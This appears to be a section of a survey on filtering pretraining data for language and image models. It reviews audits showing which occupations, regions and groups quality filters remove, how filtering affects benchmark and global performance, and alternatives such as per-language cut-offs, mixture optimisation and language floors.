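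### Audits of text filters

In the first large audit of such a filter, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the one used for GPT-3, a 2020 model, and ran it on articles from US high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not match other measures of quality, such as factual accuracy or literary acclaim.

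In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the question to 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where the owners describe themselves. They used software to extract each owner's topic, occupation and location, then ran one other page from each site through ten filters from the literature, some for quality and some for detecting English.

They tried two cut-offs for each scoring filter, keeping only the top 10% of pages or removing only the bottom 10%. The table shows the occupations and roles at the extremes for four quality classifiers.

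| Reference text | Most often kept in the top 10% | Most often removed in the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developers, 43% | Home inspectors, 31% |
| Wikipedia, Reddit links and books | Correspondents, 38% | Home inspectors, 33% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Correspondents, 32% | Quilters, 25% |
| Wikipedia | Laureates, 35% | Wedding planners, 21% |

If a filter's scores were unrelated to occupation, every figure would be near 10%. Lucy and colleagues counted only roles that appeared on at least 1,000 websites, so chance cannot explain gaps this wide. The filters give higher scores to pages that resemble their reference text. Reddit users link to pages about software, and Wikipedia articles cite the news.

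Simple rules also affect groups unequally. One of the ten filters, taken from the earlier language model Gopher, removes pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols, or that lack common English words. It removed 47% of pages from sites about fashion and women, compared with 19% from legal sites. The selection rates are therefore 53% and 81%, and their ratio of 0.65 would fail the 80% rule. Differences between regions were much smaller. The filter removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe, a selection-rate ratio of 0.93.

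Location had a larger effect on the filters that detect English. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of those pages mixed English with another language, and others were in English but contained many local names that the software misread. Asian pages still had the lowest English scores after the researchers accounted for topic and length.

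The filters did not always give higher scores to pages from more privileged sources. Nearly all of them scored individuals' pages above organizations' pages, though Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organizations can pay editors. A country's scores were not significantly related to its gross domestic product. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower, but the relationship was weak. The researchers did not examine race or gender, because few people state them on such pages and guessing them risks error.

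### The audit of CLIP filtering

Hong and colleagues studied demographic groups in DataComp's pool. They inferred attributes such as gender, age, religion and sexuality from the pictures and captions, and used web addresses to study where the data came from. CLIP filtering excluded data related to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates. It was more likely to keep data related to Western countries than data related to other countries, and it kept stock photos and pages from US and British news sites far more often than average.

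Some of the groups with high exclusion rates were already rare in the pool, a pattern Hong and colleagues call exclusion amplification. Suppose a group appears in 2% of the pairs, and the filter keeps 20% of those, compared with 30% of all pairs. The group's share falls to 2% × 20/30, or about 1.3%, of the filtered set. A floor at the group's share of the pool would prevent this, but it would need a group label for each of the 12.8 billion pairs.

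The audit's labels are guesses, unlike the self-descriptions that Lucy and colleagues used. The audit also stops at the filtering step, so it doesn't show whether the exclusions made any model worse. Exclusion isn't always harmful either, since, as Lucy and colleagues point out, some people would rather keep their work out of training data for reasons of copyright or consent.

### What filtering buys

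Developers filter web data because doing so improves results on the tests they use. Nait Saada and colleagues trained small language models on progressively stricter selections from a web collection and tested them on school science questions. Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter with four of the five reference sets, but with the fifth, a collection of mathematical web pages, it fell when the selection became too narrow.

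Using a reference set to train a filter can produce a better model than training on the set directly. The researchers built a reference set from the top 20% of their web collection, large enough to train a model without repeating any data. A model trained on this set answered 50.1% of the questions correctly. When they instead used the set to train a new filter, then trained a model on the top 1% of pages by the new scores, accuracy was 53.8%.

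The researchers think filtering helps mainly by removing bad pages, not by finding pages that resemble the reference set. Strict filtering often made models worse at predicting the reference text. They therefore advise against keeping only a tiny "golden" subset, partly because small high-quality sets lack diversity. Following this advice also helps groups near the cut-off, since a mild filter keeps more of every group.

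A definition of quality that works in one language may not help in another. For Arabic, *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) compared two classifiers. The stricter one, based on educational value, kept 136.9 billion words, compared with 170.6 billion for the other, and produced the more accurate model. But for German, *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) found that a filter for textbook quality did no better than leaving the data unfiltered, while a filter based on DCLM's reference set did better.

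Filtering also saves computing time. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained one model on 5 billion English image-text pairs selected by CLIP and another on 5 billion chosen at random from English pages. They tested both on benchmarks they call Western-centric, such as recognizing objects in ImageNet photos. The model trained on filtered data reached an average error of 23.8% after seeing 5 billion examples, while the other was still at 24.6% after 20 billion.

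### The same models on other tests

Wang and colleagues also tested the models on photos from around the world. In some tests, the models had to identify the object or landmark in the photo, and in others, where the photo was taken. The table gives average error after 30 billion examples. The last column is for a second filter, a classifier the researchers trained on raw web data to spot mismatched captions.

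| Tests | Random English pairs | CLIP filter | Second filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western-centric benchmarks | 23.2% | 22.1% | 23.4% |
| Naming objects and landmarks worldwide | 33.3% | 35.0% | 41.6% |
| Guessing a photo's location | 65.7% | 74.9% | 81.9% |

CLIP filtering lowered error by 1.1 points on the Western-centric tests but raised it by 5.5 points on the other six tests combined. The random pairs were also in English, so dropping other languages cannot explain the loss. The second filter did worse on those six tests, so the loss was not limited to CLIP.

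Early in training, after 1 billion examples, the CLIP filter's advantage on the Western-centric tests was 3.4 points, and its disadvantage on the other tests was only 0.8. So a developer limited to a short training run loses little by filtering, while one who trains for longer loses more, because the unfiltered model needs time to learn from rare material that the filter mostly removes.

The CLIP filter mostly hurt location guessing, where it raised error by 9.2 points. A model that confuses a street in Kenya with one in Brazil contains less information about both places, but it may still work well for people there. Error rose by 1.8 points on naming objects, a task closer to what users need.

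Some groups that might be expected to lose the most accuracy from filtering lost less than others. On one set of everyday objects photographed in six regions, error rose in every region, but the increase was smallest in Africa, from 7.9% to 8.4%. In Europe, it rose from 5.2% to 6.0%. On photos of household items, error rose by 0.8 points for the poorest homes and by 3.4 points for the richest. The filtered model did better on one test of gender bias. It labeled a random picture "male" rather than "female" about 64% of the time, compared with about 81% for the unfiltered model.

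These figures fit a general loss of variety better than a loss confined to poor or non-Western groups. They are consistent with the findings of Hong and colleagues, who measured what the filter removed, not how a model performed afterward. But they mean that a group's exclusion rate poorly predicts how much worse the model will perform for that group.

Extra data that looks redundant on one test can be the only source of rare kinds of examples that matter on another. Wang and colleagues trained models of the same size for the same number of steps on 10 billion and 100 billion unfiltered pairs. The larger pool made no significant difference on Western-centric tests, but it raised accuracy at identifying where photos of household items were taken from 35.9% to 41.7%.

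### A filter that removed the writing

The clearest recent loss from filtering is in pictures that contain text. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), from MOSI Intelligence and its partners, compares two early versions of an image generator. One was trained on about 1.18 billion deduplicated pictures with captions. The other was trained on the 43% of them that also passed rules on size, shape, brightness, color saturation, visual complexity, watermarks and how natural the picture looked.

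| Measure | Without the extra filter | With it |
|---|---|---|
| DPG-Bench (following detailed prompts) | 82.42 | 82.41 |
| GenEval (placing and counting objects) | 0.648 | 0.624 |
| OneIG (average of five skills) | 0.436 | 0.348 |
| OneIG, text rendering only | 0.524 | 0.118 |

The filtered model's text-rendering score fell by more than three-quarters. OneIG is the unweighted average of five scores, and text rendering accounts for about 92% of its drop. A developer who checked only DPG-Bench would have thought the filter was harmless.

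The report does not test which rule removed the posters and documents. Several could have, since a page of print is mostly white, visually simple, and unlike a natural scene. Each rule is reasonable for catching blank or broken pictures, but a picture had to pass all of them, so a poster or document was removed if it failed any one.

The evidence comes from one training run per version, with a much smaller model than the final one. Still, the filtered model scored worse on a measure of overall image quality at all 32 points where the team checked it, though the team warns that this measure may be unfair when training sets differ. The team dropped the extra filter and kept pictures with defects such as watermarks or blurred faces. It mentioned those defects in the captions so that the model could learn what they are.

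Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) came to a similar view with a smaller, curated collection. In *FineVision*, they gave each question-and-answer pair about a picture four quality ratings. They found that keeping the full range of data gave better results than filtering aggressively by the ratings. They published the ratings so that others could reweight the data.

### A cut-off for each language

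A developer can keep using the scores by applying them within groups. The simplest way is to replace the single cut-off for the whole pool with a percentile for each group, such as the top 10% of each language. Each language then keeps the same share of the data as before filtering. This method needs only a language label for each document, which software can assign with little computation for most widely used languages.

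*Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) tests this kind of selection on FineWeb-2, a collection covering more than 1,000 languages. It keeps the top 10% of documents and compares models trained on them with models trained on unfiltered data, separately for languages such as French and German. A cut-off per language keeps each language represented, but some of the filters favored short documents, so longer ones can still be underrepresented.

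The scores may be less reliable for small languages. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) found that its scoring models improved by about 7 percentage points when given up to 8,192 tokens (word pieces) of each document instead of the first 512. For languages with little data, such as Irish and Maltese, the gain was as much as 12 points. Better scoring within a group changes which of its pages are kept, but not how many.

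Percentiles also preserve any imbalance already in the pool. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) labels the pages of FineWeb and FineWeb-2 by region and cultural topic, and finds that some regions have more than 100 times as much material as others. A filter that kept exactly 10% of each region's pages would leave that ratio unchanged.

### Choosing quality and mixture together

A developer can search for better proportions instead of preserving the pool's. *Organize the Web* (Wettig et al., 2025) presents WebOrganizer, which sorts English web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials or news articles. A large language model labels a sample of pages, and small classifiers trained on those labels sort the rest. The researchers then train many small models on different mixtures, fit a formula that predicts test performance from the mixture, and use it to choose the share of each topic and format.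 Adjusting the mixture this way improved on selecting by quality score alone.

*QuaDMix* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) handles quality and domain mixture together. It gives each document several quality scores and a domain label, then uses a formula to compute the document's chance of being included. The formula's settings can differ by domain, so one domain might keep only its best pages while another keeps mediocre ones too. Like WebOrganizer, it searches for the best settings using small models and a formula fitted to their results. The paper reports an average improvement of 7.2% across several benchmarks, and better results than handling quality and mixture separately.

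Both methods balance topics to raise scores on the target tests. A topic gets more places if it helps on those tests, and a topic the tests don't cover can end up with fewer than before. Both methods also group pages by kind of content and set no minimum for the people who write the pages or appear in them, so they would correct the exclusions that Hong and colleagues found only by accident.

### A floor filled by repetition

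Wang and colleagues tried something closer to a true minimum share. Seven languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Maori, together made up only 0.8% of their unfiltered data. The researchers raised each to 1% of the examples the model saw during training and left the remaining 93% in its original proportions. The table gives average errors for the models trained on 100 billion pairs.

| Tests | Before | After |
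|---|---|---|
| Matching pictures and captions, seven rare languages | 75.0% | 70.1% |
| The same, other languages | 45.4% | 45.8% |
| Western-centric benchmarks | 26.9% | 27.6% |
| Cultural diversity | 44.0% | 43.3% |

The floor raised scores by about five points for the seven languages and lowered them by less than one point elsewhere. The gain on cultural diversity is doubtful because scores on those tests fell slightly when the dataset had 1 billion or 10 billion pairs.

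Repetition has limits when a group has very little data. Maori started at 0.001% of the pool, so reaching 1% meant showing each example about 1,000 times. The error rate for finding the right picture for a Maori caption fell only from 99.6% to 96.2%. Telugu started with 36 times as much data, and its error rate on the same test fell from 83.0% to 80.2%.

This study also measured results for demographic groups, which most work on data mixtures does not. The language floor did not improve those results. Error in classifying people by perceived race rose from 46.0% to 47.4%, and error in classifying them by perceived gender stayed at about 5%. Average error on everyday objects photographed in different regions rose from 4.8% to 5.4%.
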